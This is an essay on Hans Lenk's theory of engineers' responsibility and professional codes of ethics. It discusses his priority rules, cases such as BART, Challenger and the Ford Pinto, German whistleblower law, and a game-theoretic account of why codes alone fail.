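# Hans Lenk on engineering ethics codes and the responsibility of engineers

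## Hans Lenk and his concept of responsibility

Hans Lenk (1935–2024) was a German philosopher of technology who asked what engineers are responsible for and what a professional code of ethics can do about it. He held a chair of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003 and died there in July 2024. Many Germans knew him first as an oarsman in the eight that won Olympic gold in Rome in 1960. ORF's *Hans Lenk, Philosoph und Olympiasieger im Rudern* (2026), an Austrian radio programme in his memory, credits him with about 150 books. The two most important for engineering ethics are *Technik und Ethik* ("Technology and Ethics", 1987), which he edited with the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl, and *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* ("Between Science and Ethics", 1992). He wrote many of the later papers with Matthias Maring, a colleague at the Karlsruhe philosophy institute, and continued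 to work on the subject into his eighties. Mieg, Lenk and Parthey's yearbook *Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2020) contains a long article by him on responsibility in science and a hundred-page bibliography of his works.

Lenk spent more than a dozen years in a working group of the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (VDI), the Association of German Engineers. A code of ethics is a written set of principles and rules of conduct that a professional association adopts for its members. In *Progress, Values, and Responsibility* (Lenk, 1997), he complained that such codes typically mention the engineer's responsibility only in general, without distinguishing its kinds or acknowledging that they can conflict. Such a code gives little help to an engineer who owes loyalty to an employer and safety to the public. Lenk therefore began with a theory of the types of responsibility. Its main division, into four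 levels, appears in the 1992 book from page 26 and in the 1987 volume from page 116, as Lenk and Maring note in *Technikbewertung* (1996). They developed the theory with diagrams and cases in their joint papers.

### An ascription with six places

Lenk treats responsibility as something people ascribe to one another. A speaker may merely report that someone is responsible for an outcome, or may call that person to account for it. Lenk considers the second, normative use basic. In *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, Lenk and Maring set a condition that keeps both uses from being arbitrary: the person must have caused the outcome, or at least have had the power to intervene in the events that led to it.

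Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, describe responsibility as a relation with six places. Someone is responsible *for* something, *towards* an addressee, *before* a body that judges or can impose sanctions, *by* some normative standard, and *within* a particular field of responsibility and action. In 1997, Lenk had counted "at least" five places and added the field as a further condition.

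An engineer who designs a dam, for example, is the bearer of responsibility for the design and its consequences. She is responsible to her supervisor, her employer, the client and the general public, including everyone who lives downstream. Lenk and Maring name technical correctness, safety, cost and feasibility as the standards that apply to her. They leave the judging body and the field open in this example, but if the dam breaks, a court may judge her, and the field would be her professional work as the law regulates it.

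Changing one element of Lenk's scheme can change the verdict. An engineer's employer, judging her drawings by cost under the terms of her contract, may be satisfied with drawings that a court, judging them for safety, finds negligent. The scheme also distinguishes between the people who may have to answer for the same disaster. A dam can break because of a wrong structural calculation, careless or even criminal work, or cheap material, and a different person answers for each of these, by a different standard.

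The six places cannot supply the standards. In Lenk and Maring's account, the bare statement that a person is responsible for a result is a formal pattern that gains content only when somebody interprets it through a role, the law or morality.

### The four levels and the DC-10 inspectors

The 1996 paper lists four levels of responsibility: responsibility for actions and their results, role responsibility, universal moral responsibility and legal responsibility. It adds religious responsibility as a possible fifth for believers. In 2002 Lenk and Maring arranged the four in two tiers. Responsibility for actions is the abstract pattern in the upper tier, and role, universal moral and legal responsibility are alternative ways of making it concrete. They compare these categories to Max Weber's ideal types, deliberately simplified models that scholars use to sort a messier reality. Real cases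 usually fall under several categories at once, and conflicts of responsibility typically arise from that overlap.

Lenk repeatedly uses an example that shows how much can depend on a single signature. In 1972, three inspectors at the Douglas aircraft plant in Long Beach, California, approved modifications to the cargo-door lock of a DC-10 airliner, although nobody had done the work. In 1974, a Turkish DC-10 crashed near Paris. Lenk calls the false approval a decisive factor in the crash, though not the only one.

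At the level of actions, Lenk distinguishes responsibility for what a person does, for what a person omits, for longer patterns of activity, and for what someone does on behalf of an institution. The inspectors signed, which was an act, and left a dangerous door as it was, which was an omission. Lenk places this combination under preventive responsibility, the duty of a test engineer or other supervisor to stop harm before it happens. He considers this duty especially characteristic of certain engineering jobs.

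Role responsibility is what a person must answer for because of a job, task or office. It may rest on a contract or a statute, or more loosely on custom and agreement. Lenk also includes personal loyalty, the duties of managers who represent a firm, liability for what others have done, and the care that a parent owes a child. An inspector who vouches for work that nobody did has failed in the role, however the act is judged on other grounds.

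Universal moral responsibility is what anyone in the same situation would owe to the people whose well-being is at stake. A job can activate it, but it is not specific to the job: anyone with authority to approve the DC-10 door would have owed the passengers the same honesty. Lenk divides it into direct responsibility towards people whom an action affects immediately, and indirect responsibility for remoter consequences, which often arise only in combination with the acts or omissions of others. Lenk and Maring class the DC-10 approval as indirect because two years and other people's failures came between the signature and the deaths. This classification does not imply that the fault was slight. The moral level also includes responsibility towards oneself, the moral responsibility of institutions, and a duty to keep one's other duties, which needs separate treatment. Lenk and Maring name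 legal responsibility as a separate level and leave it largely to lawyers.

### Why keeping a contract is a moral matter

In this scheme, Lenk treats the duties of a job as connected to morality rather than opposed to it. He grants that many contractual duties are ethically neutral in content, since nobody's life or well-being depends on them. A promise to deliver a set of drawings by Friday is one example. Yet breaking the promise without good reason is wrong, so there is a moral duty to keep it. Lenk calls this a higher-level responsibility because it is a duty to fulfil other duties, which does not in itself mean that it outranks them. He compares it with the moral duty to obey the law.

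Lenk and Maring extend the same reasoning to promises in general and to the ethical standards of professional organisations. An engineer whose association has a code that protects public safety therefore has two obligations to protect it, one that anyone in her position would have to the public and one that she has as a member who has undertaken to follow the code. However, the higher-level duty holds as a universal moral duty only if fulfilling the contract, role or code does not contradict an overriding moral norm.

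An engineer whose employer asks for silence about a defect has moral reasons both to speak and to stay silent, because loyalty to a contract has moral weight. Lenk's priority rules, his ordered list of obligations, set out which reason should normally give way.

Ropohl, his former co-editor, would keep role responsibility out of engineering ethics altogether. In his chapter for Maring's collection *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), he points out that the Mafia also has well-defined roles and tasks, and that hardly anyone would grant them a moral character. He considers it morally irrelevant at first sight that a person does what others expect of the job, since only the circumstances and consequences can show whether doing it was admirable or vile. He cares instead about what engineers can answer for to themselves once they have understood what society expects of them. His own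 table of responsibility has seven questions about who answers for what, before whom, when and so on, each with three possible answers, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. The norms he accepts are moral rules, the values of society and the laws of the state, but not the duties of a job.

Lenk's view is closer to Ropohl's than it may seem. In his chapter of the same book, he explains that he prefers the term "universal moral" because the Mafia, too, has a morality. His scheme answers Ropohl by separating the role from the duty to fulfil it. The role may be neutral or wicked, but the duty to fulfil it becomes a universal moral one only if it does not conflict with overriding norms. A gangster's orders to hurt people clearly fail that test, while the inspectors' instructions to check a cargo door easily pass it. Lenk also has a practical reason for including roles in his theory. Engineers get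 into trouble because the job demands one thing and the public interest another, and a theory that leaves out the demands of the job cannot describe that conflict.

Part of Ropohl's objection still stands, because whether a role duty is morally binding depends mostly on the proviso. Lenk and Maring also leave it unclear whether a role duty that fails the test has moral weight but is outweighed, or never had any. The gangster's duty fits the description of one that never had moral weight. But an engineer who breaks a promise of confidentiality to warn the public has broken a real promise, though for a sufficient reason, so her duty is better described as outweighed.

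### Responsibility in groups

All the examples so far involve at least one identifiable person. Large technical projects often do not, and Lenk thought that looking for a single culprit fails there. In 1996 Lenk and Maring distinguished two difficulties. The problem of dilution arises when hundreds or thousands of people work on a project, with the labour divided both between departments and up and down the hierarchy. Each person's part becomes so small and anonymous that responsibility seems to disappear. The problem of accumulation arises when many people, without coordinating, each contribute an amount too small to do damage, but the amounts together do serious harm, as can happen with pollution.

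Lenk and Maring illustrate the puzzle with a story from the economist W. A. Jöhr, though they do not know whether it ever happened. A village of wine-growers wants to thank its clergyman with a barrel of wine, and each grower agrees to pour in two litres of his best. At the celebration someone taps the barrel, and only water comes out. Two litres of water would go unnoticed in a barrel of good wine, so each grower could save his own wine at the expense of the others, provided that the others were honest. Who is responsible for the water? One could name the whole village, every single grower, or every grower to some fraction.

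Lenk and Maring answer by distinguishing the legal duty to compensate from moral responsibility. The duty to compensate can be divided fairly well, and the village could charge every grower for two litres of wine. Moral responsibility does not divide in this way, because each grower broke his word completely and, even if there are a hundred of them, none can claim to have done only a hundredth of a wrong. Several people can still share moral responsibility by bearing it jointly for a common result, which is what Lenk and Maring mean by co-responsibility.

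A person also cannot pass moral responsibility on to someone else. A manager can delegate tasks and powers, along with the role responsibility that goes with them, but may still be responsible for them. Likewise, carrying out an order does not generally excuse someone at the bottom of the hierarchy.

Lenk and Maring hold, however, that people in a group bear different amounts of moral responsibility depending on their power, influence and knowledge. Responsibility therefore rises with a person's formal authority and place in the decision structure. Lenk had argued as early as 1979 that wider possibilities of action bring wider responsibilities. The head of an inspection department who knows that a door is unsafe would bear more responsibility than a clerk who files the papers. Lenk and Maring recommend comparing responsibility as greater, smaller or equal, and advise against using percentages.

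Moral responsibility can be indivisible and still come in degrees, as long as the degrees do not add up to a fixed total. One person may be more to blame than another without making the other less to blame, and adding someone to the group does not reduce anyone's responsibility. Percentages are misleading because they suggest a fixed total to be divided. Lenk and Maring are not quite consistent on this point. They write that the number of people involved cannot diminish moral responsibility, but then allow that a growing number might in fact tend to reduce the personal share. They also present their theses on distribution as working hypotheses and think that only general rules are possible. For a particular firm, someone would still have to find out who knew what and who could have prevented the harm.

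### Companies as bearers of responsibility

Identifying everyone involved may not account for all the responsibility. The American firm Manville produced asbestos in the 1930s knowing that it made workers ill, and did not tell them. By the time the victims could bring their claims, the directors of that period had long gone. Lenk and Maring think it is wrong to blame the new directors personally for what their predecessors did, and equally wrong to conclude that nobody owes the victims anything. They argue that the firm itself remains morally responsible even when the people in it change. Manville eventually had to stay in business and put profits towards compensating the surviving victims and the families of the dead.

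Lenk bases corporate responsibility on the idea of secondary action, which a group performs through the actions of its members. A parliament, for example, can pass a law only through its members' votes, but no single member passes it. Companies act in the same way, and their actions have real effects, so they can bear a responsibility that does not reduce to that of their managers and engineers.

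The American philosopher Peter French went further in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), treating the corporation as a moral person, much as the law treats it as a legal person. Lenk rejects that step, though he describes the matter as open to discussion. He and Maring want to hold corporations responsible in order to influence how they behave and how they distribute decisions internally. For them, whether a corporation is a person in a metaphysical sense is not decisive. They borrow from French the use of public shaming, which he called the "Hester Prynne sanction" after the heroine of Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*. Their example of public pressure is the 1995 consumer boycott that kept an oil company from sinking its Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic.

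This practical argument proves less than French wanted, because shaming a company can work even if the company doesn't deserve it. This is less of a problem for Lenk than for French, because Lenk regards all responsibility as something people ascribe, which requires good reasons but not a special kind of entity. He and Maring nevertheless refuse to ascribe responsibility to computer systems, because they hold that computers are not moral beings and that humans must bear full responsibility for their use.

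Corporate responsibility does not excuse individuals either. Because a company acts only through people, Lenk and Maring hold that its responsibility would be empty without theirs. They also hold that anyone who takes a morally relevant part in the company's actions is personally responsible. If the management of an aircraft manufacturer leaves a known danger uncorrected, the company is responsible for that, but the inspector who signed for the door is still responsible for having signed.

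## When an engineer's job and conscience conflict

### The priority rules

Lenk wrote his priority rules for people who know that two of their responsibilities conflict and who have to choose between them. He adapted the first four from *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985) by the American philosopher Patricia Werhane. His longest list, in Maring's collection of 2009, has twenty rules. In shortened form, the first eleven are:

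1. Weigh the moral rights of everyone affected. These rights come before considerations of utility.
2. If equally important basic rights conflict and no solution satisfies them all, seek a compromise that considers everyone equally.
3. Only then choose the solution that does the least harm to all parties.
4. Only after that weigh benefits against harm.
5. If a conflict between the parties remains practically insoluble, divide burdens and benefits fairly, either about equally or in a proportion that one can justify.
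6. Universal and direct moral responsibility comes before limited, non-moral obligations.
7. Universal moral responsibility normally comes before role responsibility.
8. Direct moral responsibility usually comes before responsibility for remote consequences.
9. Universal and direct moral responsibility comes before corporate responsibility.
10. The public good comes before particular non-moral interests.
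11. In case of doubt, safety comes before economy.

The rights in rule 1 come from Werhane and include the rights to life, security and subsistence, freedom, equal consideration and private property. Rule 11 comes from DIN 31000, a German technical standard. Under it, designers should reach the safety goal in the most economical way that makes technical sense, but safety takes precedence if it conflicts with economy. Lenk remarks that one could derive this from rules 3 and 4.

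The list grew over the years. An early English version by Lenk and Maring has ten rules, with the DIN standard quoted below them. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, Lenk and Maring say there are ten rules but list seventeen, having added safety, the environment and concrete humanity. By 2002 they had merged some of these, leaving fifteen. Most of the later additions concern future generations. The English versions of rule 3 also allow a solution that "maximises the utility" for everyone, which introduces utility a step too early. The 2009 version of the rule mentions only harm, which makes it clear that basic rights come first, then avoiding harm, then utility.

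Lenk and Maring present the rules as valid prima facie, meaning a weightier moral obligation can override them in a particular case. But in *Engineering, Management, and Ethics* they seem to exempt the four rules taken from Werhane.

### Waste in the river

Lenk gives the example of an employer who tells an engineer to tip waste into the river at night, which he says has happened on the Rhine. Doing so would break environmental law and harm the public, and Lenk asks what the "poor" engineer is supposed to do. He does not answer rule by rule, but the answer is easy to reconstruct.

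People downstream have rights to life and security, which under rule 1 come before anything the firm might save. The firm and the engineer also have rights, because the firm has its property and the engineer needs the wage to live on. But rule 2 calls for a compromise only if equal rights conflict insolubly, and the firm can keep its property and pay for lawful disposal. Rule 3 gives the same result, since poisoned water does more harm than a disposal bill. The savings count only at rule 4, after the earlier rules have settled the matter. Following the instruction is part of the engineer's role responsibility, but that gives way under rule 7, and rule 10 puts the public's interest before the firm's, so the engineer should refuse.

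The rules are much less clear about what she should do next. They do not settle whether she must also report the firm, or to whom, or what she owes anyone if the firm dismisses her and has someone else open the valve. Losing her job would put her own subsistence at risk. Lenk's list ranks obligations but does not determine who should bear the burden of meeting them.

### Future generations and concrete humanity

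Rule 8 is harder to apply. Lenk gives direct responsibility priority because it is urgent and because duties to distant people are limited, but he makes this priority depend on how grave and lasting the consequences are. Rule 17 gives "very high priority" to the survival and quality of life of future generations, and under rule 19, people today should not close off important options for them.

Suppose a chemical store is leaking. A crew can safely seal it where it stands, but the poison will reach the groundwater in a century. If they dig it out instead, some of them will probably fall ill. Rule 8 supports sealing the store, while its qualification and rule 17 support digging it out. The phrase "very high" doesn't rank these demands against each other, and no rule fixes how much future illness outweighs illness now. Lenk asks for a "proportioned" combination of such demands, which leaves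 the weighing to the person making the decision. At a 1981 conference on law and technology, he had also called for an ombudsman to represent future generations.

The last rule causes a different difficulty. Concrete humanity requires judging by what is humane in the particular situation, not by abstract principle alone. Rule 15 places it above abstract demands and universal principles, and rule 20 repeats this for someone who must combine several responsibilities in one decision. Lenk and Maring give the example of an intensive care doctor who must decide whether a measure is still reasonable for the patient. The commandment not to kill and medical ethics both apply, but the doctor must also consider what is humane for this patient.

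If concrete humanity outranked everything else, it could undermine the other rules, including the rights in rule 1, which are also universal principles. A manager could appeal to humanity to defend dumping the waste, because the works would otherwise close and two hundred families would lose their income. Lenk guards against this in his note on rule 20 in Maring's collection. He writes that concrete humanity does not fit into a formal rule and is a call for personal commitment, or at most a "meta-rule" against letting general principles displace the people in the case. On this reading, it guides the use of the other rules but cannot cancel them. This position is easier to defend, but it leaves Lenk relying on judgement in the hardest cases, without a ranking.

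### Three engineers at BART

Lenk's main example of engineers who put the public first is the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) case. BART was building a rail network around San Francisco with automatic train control. Holger Hjortsvang, an experienced systems engineer, and Max Blankenzee, a young programmer analyst, worked on the control system. According to the encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, both worried about the work of the subcontractor, Westinghouse, and Hjortsvang was especially worried that there was no systems engineering group to oversee it. They told their managers orally and in writing, and their managers answered "don't make trouble". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer who monitored the installation and testing of equipment, reported sloppy work, and his managers ignored him.

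In November 1971 the three went in confidence to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, and gave him written material. In *Einige Technik-Katastrophen im Lichte der Ingenieurethik* ("Some Technical Disasters in the Light of Engineering Ethics"), Lenk stresses that it was Helix who informed the local press. In Friedlander's account, Hjortsvang describes approaching Helix as a last attempt to get management's attention, and says he thought publicity would be the worst thing for their proposals. On 2 March 1972 BART's general manager dismissed all three. Lenk writes that the manager gave no reason, but Hjortsvang recalls an accusation of disloyalty.

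The engineers sued for $885,000. Engineering societies in California took up their cause without success, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) supported them with a brief. But the three had concealed from management that they had prompted Helix to intervene. Lenk says the proceedings ended because of this concealment, which he regards as a formal error with no bearing on the main issue. Short of money and without secure jobs, the engineers accepted an out-of-court settlement that was not especially favourable. BART managers made it harder for one of them to find work by calling him a troublemaker.

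The public took little notice until the safety system failed and a train crashed, injuring several people. Later independent studies confirmed the engineers' warnings, according to Lenk. Unger writes in *The BART Case* that an IEEE society gave the three its first Award for Outstanding Service in the Public Interest in 1978. Each received a certificate and $750.

Lenk maintains that the engineers kept entirely to official channels. This is generous, since they bypassed their managers, approached a board member in confidence, and then hid it. An employer can reasonably expect honesty from its engineers even if it is wrong about its trains. Lenk also credits them with preventing fatal accidents, which is hard to establish because BART dismissed them and a train crashed anyway. Still, his main judgement seems right, because they had tried their managers first, the defect was real, and the passengers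 could not protect themselves.

### Challenger and the Ford Pinto

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, Allen McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, engineers at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned NASA that rubber sealing rings could fail in the cold expected the next morning. NASA's project manager pressed for a launch. Robert Lund, a senior engineer at Thiokol, sided with the two until his superior told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund then dropped his objection, and the project manager passed on Thiokol's approval without mentioning the doubts. The shuttle exploded after 73 seconds, and all seven astronauts died. McDonald and Boisjoly testified to the inquiry, and Thiokol moved them to another department, which they considered a punishment.

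Lenk and Maring ask whether the two roles differ ethically. Under Lenk's theory, the most important responsibility, universal moral responsibility, cannot differ between them because it does not depend on a person's role.

The Ford Pinto was a small American car whose petrol tank could rupture when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lenk writes that Ford built the machine tools before it crash-tested the prototypes, and refused to fit an $11 plastic buffer or a $5 rubber lining. He quotes a senior engineer who said that Ford would have dismissed anyone who kept pressing the head of the company about safety. *Pinto Madness*, a magazine exposé by Dowie (1977), similarly describes competition with Volkswagen and rushed production.

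But Lenk's figures are far too high. He gives about 9,000 deaths in four years and says nearly 20 million of these dangerous small cars had been delivered by 1977. Ford built only a little over three million Pintos in total. Dowie's article estimated at least 500 burn deaths and possibly 900, so Lenk's death toll is ten times Dowie's upper figure. The Autopian, a motoring site, quotes Dowie's estimate and disputes it using government accident data. When NHTSA, the American road safety agency, investigated the Pinto in the late 1970s, it found 27 deaths from fires after rear-end collisions.

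Lenk also reprints a cost-benefit table:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | |
| Injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | |
| Burnt vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Changes to cars | 11 million | $11 | |
| Changes to light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | |
| All costs | | | $137 million |

The sums are correct, but Lenk misreads their purpose. He presents the table as Ford's comparison between the price of a safer tank and the damages and legal costs of rear-end collisions. The Ford memorandum dealt with fires after rollovers and covered all manufacturers' vehicles, not just the Pinto. It estimated the benefit to society rather than the cost to Ford, and based its values for deaths and injuries on NHTSA's.

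Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) reports the writer Malcolm Gladwell's view that Ford engineered the Pinto no differently from comparable cars and that its safety record was similar. This does not clear Ford, because a car with an ordinary safety record can still have a particular defect, and Dowie found that Ford's engineers had discovered the weakness in tests before production. But Gladwell's view weakens Lenk's use of the case, because the more ordinary the danger was, the harder it is to blame individual engineers for not going to the newspapers.

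### Must morality be bought with martyrdom?

Lenk blames management in all three cases and then compares the engineers. The Pinto engineers fulfilled their role responsibility by following instructions, but Lenk thinks they "failed" morally in a certain sense, because they neither kept up their criticism nor took it outside the firm. In his view, only the BART engineers consistently met their moral responsibility to the public. He uses Challenger mainly to show economic interests overriding safety, and makes no similar judgment of McDonald and Boisjoly. They had warned about the seals for years and repeated the warning to NASA, but they did not alert the public either. If going public is the test, Lenk needs to explain why he judges the Pinto engineers more harshly.

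The BART engineers bore the whole risk themselves, so Lenk asks whether acting morally must require martyrdom. If it does, he says, we can hardly hope that moral responsibility will become widespread in working life, let alone rely on it. He concludes that law, ethics and justice all require effective protection for engineers against such consequences in future. He considers it debatable whether engineers who are not heroic, and who may have families to support, have failed morally.

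Lenk's answer thus concerns what society should do for engineers and leaves open what an engineer should do in the meantime. His theory offers a way to fill this gap, because it ties the degree of responsibility to power and knowledge. An engineer who stays silent for fear of losing her job may therefore fail to meet an obligation and still deserve much less blame than the managers who made her afraid.

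### Ropohl's limits to individual responsibility

Günter Ropohl thinks even engineers who are willing to act can do little on their own. His chapter in Maring's collection opens with the Berlin Congress Hall, whose roof partly collapsed in May 1980 (Ropohl gives 1981), killing one person and injuring four. The former head of prestressed-concrete development at one of the construction firms had helped build the hall and recognised by 1973 that it needed repairs. He told the firm's board several times, orally and in writing. The firm told him to keep quiet, relations soured, and he took early retirement under a settlement in the labour court. He did not alert the public, out of loyalty to the firm and his profession, and there was no neutral body that could have intervened discreetly.

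Ropohl argues that several things, including competence, limit what an engineer can answer for. Engineers work under time pressure, and nobody can know every consequence of a technology or every value it affects. Engineers also may not impose their personal values on everyone else, since people who would bear a risk must have a say in it. Ropohl still expects engineers to ask what their work is for, and to voice their suspicions early when they notice a side effect they cannot judge, such as radiation from electronic devices.

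Another limit, according to Ropohl, is that engineers are responsible only to the extent that they have the power to act, and the division of labour leaves each of them with very little power. People who build a diesel engine cannot always know whether the buyer will put it in a bulldozer or a rocket launcher. Within a project, one colleague asks the right question, a second thinks of a solution and a third remembers how to carry it out. Afterwards, none of them can say who should have foreseen an unwelcome side effect.

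The most severe limit is employment law. More than three quarters of engineers are employees or civil servants, and their contracts allow the employer to give them instructions and demand confidentiality. Ropohl discusses the German "doctors' case", in which physicians refused to study a radiation-protection drug for a pharmaceutical company because the drug might have a military use in a nuclear war. The company dismissed them. The Federal Labour Court recognised their right to follow their own conscience and rejected any review of that decision by outsiders. But the ruling protects an employee from dismissal only if the employer can offer other work. Refusal is also often ineffective, since a less scrupulous colleague can take over. The Berlin engineer had nothing to refuse, because the wrong was the firm's failure to repair the roof.

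Lenk accepts much of this. He too rejects the search for a single culprit in large projects, and in the same collection he grants that engineers cannot keep the public good in mind in every task. He also agrees that appeals to individuals need institutional support. But Ropohl thinks an individual's responsibility shrinks to a marginal share in a large organisation, while Lenk and Maring generally deny that sharing responsibility diminishes it.

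Ropohl's points about competence and power are strongest for harm that nobody foresaw or that many people caused together, but they apply less well to the cases he and Lenk describe. Boisjoly knew about the seals, Hjortsvang about the train control and the Berlin engineer about the roof. Each told people who could have acted, so the main obstacle was the employer. Lenk and Maring call for legal support for ethical employees under pressure, and Ropohl similarly demands unconditional protection against dismissal for those who refuse work or alert the public on grounds of conscience.

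### What the law now protects

When Ropohl wrote, German courts still did not excuse employees who broke confidentiality for reasons of conscience. But proposals had appeared in 2008 to protect whistleblowers, meaning here people who report a danger or wrong to outsiders after, or instead of, reporting it inside the organisation. A 2019 EU directive required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Germany implemented it about eighteen months late with the Whistleblower Protection Act (Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz), which came into force in July 2023.

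As enacted, the Act requires employers with at least fifty staff to set up an internal reporting office, and allows employees to go directly to an external one run by the state. It forbids reprisals and provides for damages. If someone suffers a disadvantage at work after making a report and attributes it to the report, the employer must prove otherwise. The Act treats going to the press as a last resort, protecting it mainly when the external office has not acted in time or there is good reason to believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

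The engineer at the river would have a strong case, because the Act covers reports of criminal offences, including unlawful water pollution. The Act also covers reports of breaches of railway safety rules, which would help an engineer in Hjortsvang's position today. But the protection depends on using the prescribed channels, so approaching a board member privately would be risky. The Berlin engineer's case would be less certain, because the Act protects reports of breaches of law, not of dangers as such. He would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that leaving the roof unrepaired was unlawful.

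The Act also protects reporting, but not refusal to work. An engineer who declines lawful work on grounds of conscience still has to rely on the principles of the doctors' case and on her employer having other work for her.

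## What codes of ethics can and cannot do

### Lenk and Maring's survey

Lenk wanted to know how much an engineer who refuses an order could rely on her association's code of ethics. He and Maring recorded about 280 codes and similar texts, including oaths for scientists and engineers, with about two thirds of them available in full. Most came from American professional bodies, especially societies of engineers and scientists. Lenk and Maring compared the texts' content, separating moral obligations from a profession's internal rules, the duties of a role and rules of priority. They also compared their form, distinguishing basic principles, general rules or "canons", and detailed guidelines.

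The codes largely agreed on principles and canons and differed mainly in their guidelines. This agreement does not settle how engineers should rank the principles. Kornwachs (2004), in *Ethics and Engineering*, observes that people often share values but rank them differently. A journalist and a politician may both believe in truth but weigh it differently when it conflicts with something else. Similarly, two associations can both endorse public welfare and loyalty to employers without telling their members which comes first.

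Lenk and Maring's main finding was that most codes state a professional ethos more than an ethics. By an ethos they mean a profession's customs and internal rules, while ethics in the strict sense concerns universal moral norms. For example, a rule against boastful advertising protects the dignity of engineers, and perhaps their income, whereas a rule against certifying an unsafe bridge protects the people who will cross it and would bind anyone with the power to certify. Codes often list both kinds of rule together. The finding is a judgement based on initial comparisons, and Lenk and Maring do not count how many codes or rules are of each kind.

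An American court case shows why the distinction matters. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbade members to compete on price, which protected their fees. When the government challenged the ban under antitrust law, the society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978.

Lenk and Maring also found that the codes were aimed too much at self-employed engineers and top managers. Most engineers in Germany and the United States are neither. A consultant can turn down a client and find another, but an employee who refuses an instruction may lose her only income. Company codes and management principles therefore affect her daily work more, and these mainly set goals for the business and its staff.

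In 2002 Lenk and Maring insisted that a code must do more than reflect the existing ethos. They refer here to a 1991 essay by Lenk, whose title places codes of ethics between "fine appearance" and "hard" everyday reality.

### From the client to the public

Lenk nevertheless sees considerable progress in the American codes. In his chapter in Maring's collection, he compares the civil engineers' code of 1914 with one that an umbrella organisation, the American Association of Engineering Societies, adopted in 1984. He says that from 1947 on, all codes included responsibility for public safety, health and welfare. The wording of the codes supports the general trend he describes, but not all the details.

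The 1914 code of the American Society of Civil Engineers had six articles, all about clients and colleagues, and none mentioned the public. An engineer had to act as his client's "faithful agent or trustee" and could not take over a colleague's job, undercut his fees or praise himself in advertisements. Lenk writes that the older codes forbade engineers to criticise one another's work, but this one allowed honest criticism. It prohibited injuring a colleague's reputation "falsely or maliciously", and reviewing his work for the same client without his knowledge or consent while he was still employed on it.

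The 1947 canons came from another umbrella body, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development. They required "due regard" for the life and health of the public, which is weaker than Lenk suggests. An engineer can have due regard for safety and still put the client first. The council did not require engineers to hold public safety, health and welfare "paramount", above their other duties, until 1974. Lenk praises the three BART engineers for putting the public good above everything, as their association's code required. But BART dismissed them in 1972, when the council's canons still had the weaker wording.

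The 1984 code kept the formula about loyal agents and trustees, but it also required engineers to accept responsibility for their actions, seek criticism of their own work and criticise the work of others fairly. Engineers who notice that their work may harm the public, now or in future, must formally tell their employer or client and, if necessary, consider disclosing it further. Lenk concludes that whistleblowing is now "permitted, indeed demanded". The code does permit it, but "demanded" goes too far, because the code only requires engineers to inform their employer or client and to consider going further, not to do so.

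Individual engineers had warned of public dangers much earlier. Lenk cites an engineering professor named Collins, who could find no outstanding case of an engineering society being the first to expose a major abuse of technology in its own field. Lenk says this is not quite true, because a mechanical engineer named Cook (usually spelled Cooke) raised the problem of air pollution within the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1908. Lenk adds that Cooke was rather isolated and tried in vain to introduce a code of ethics there. The example therefore supports Collins, since the society did not follow the member who spoke up.

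### What a code achieves

Lenk thinks a code can make engineers more sensitive to questions of responsibility, start a debate within associations and firms, and strengthen the position of someone who objects. For example, an engineer who warns the public under the 1984 code can answer a charge of disloyalty by showing that her profession foresaw such a warning. Lenk considers public debate especially important because it checks power in a democracy.

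In the German research report *Normenkodizes in Unternehmen und Verbänden* ("Codes of Norms in Companies and Associations"), Wollasch describes codes as "soft law", halfway between personal morality and statute. They can fill a gap before a legislature has acted, and they can draw on expert knowledge that a general law lacks. They may also prevent damage, whereas laws often take effect only after it has happened. Members may accept such rules more readily because they come from their own ranks. But Wollasch also points out that an industry can use a code defensively, to make legislation seem unnecessary. Such a code may protect the industry from the public as much as it protects the public. Her examples are the chemical industry's commitments and the cigarette industry's limits on advertising.

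Lenk is much less confident that codes change conduct on their own. He criticises the American hope that a code will produce "the ethical engineer", who then does the right thing unprompted. General wording leaves an engineer to work out what it requires in her case, and without a procedure, nobody can settle disputes about what it means. Lenk reports that even when cases reached the NSPE's ethics committee, many concerned advertising, unfair competition or improper advantage rather than the effects of engineering on society or the environment. Professional ethos thus tends to displace ethics in practice as well as in the text of the codes.

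### The social trap

Lenk and Maring also describe what they call a social trap, in which people who follow a code often suffer for it, while people who break it can profit, especially if they can hide the breach.

Suppose two consulting engineers, A and B, compete for contracts, and their code requires an expensive safety check that clients cannot see. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

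| | B keeps the code | B breaks the code |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the code | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the code | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B does the check, A gets 4 by skipping it and only 3 by doing it. If B skips it, A gets 1 by skipping it too and nothing by doing it. A therefore does better by breaking the code whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by doing the check.

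Unlike an appeal to conscience, a penalty can change these numbers. Breaking the code always gains an engineer one point, so an expected penalty of more than one point removes the temptation. But if the association detects only one breach in ten, the penalty must exceed ten points, far more than anyone can earn in the table. Lenk and Maring conclude that codes alone cannot solve such problems of control, sanctions and trust.

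The table leaves out the employer. An employed engineer may skip the check because her manager tells her to, even if she gains nothing herself. Penalising her would then put pressure on the wrong person.

### Lenk's remedies

Lenk and Maring want associations to separate moral duties more clearly from the profession's internal rules. This would make compliance easier to monitor, because a committee would know which complaints concern the public. They also want codes to distinguish moral rules from moral ideals, as Hennessey and Gert do. An association can reasonably punish a member for breaking a rule by hiding a danger, but not for falling short of an ideal by doing too little to improve the world.

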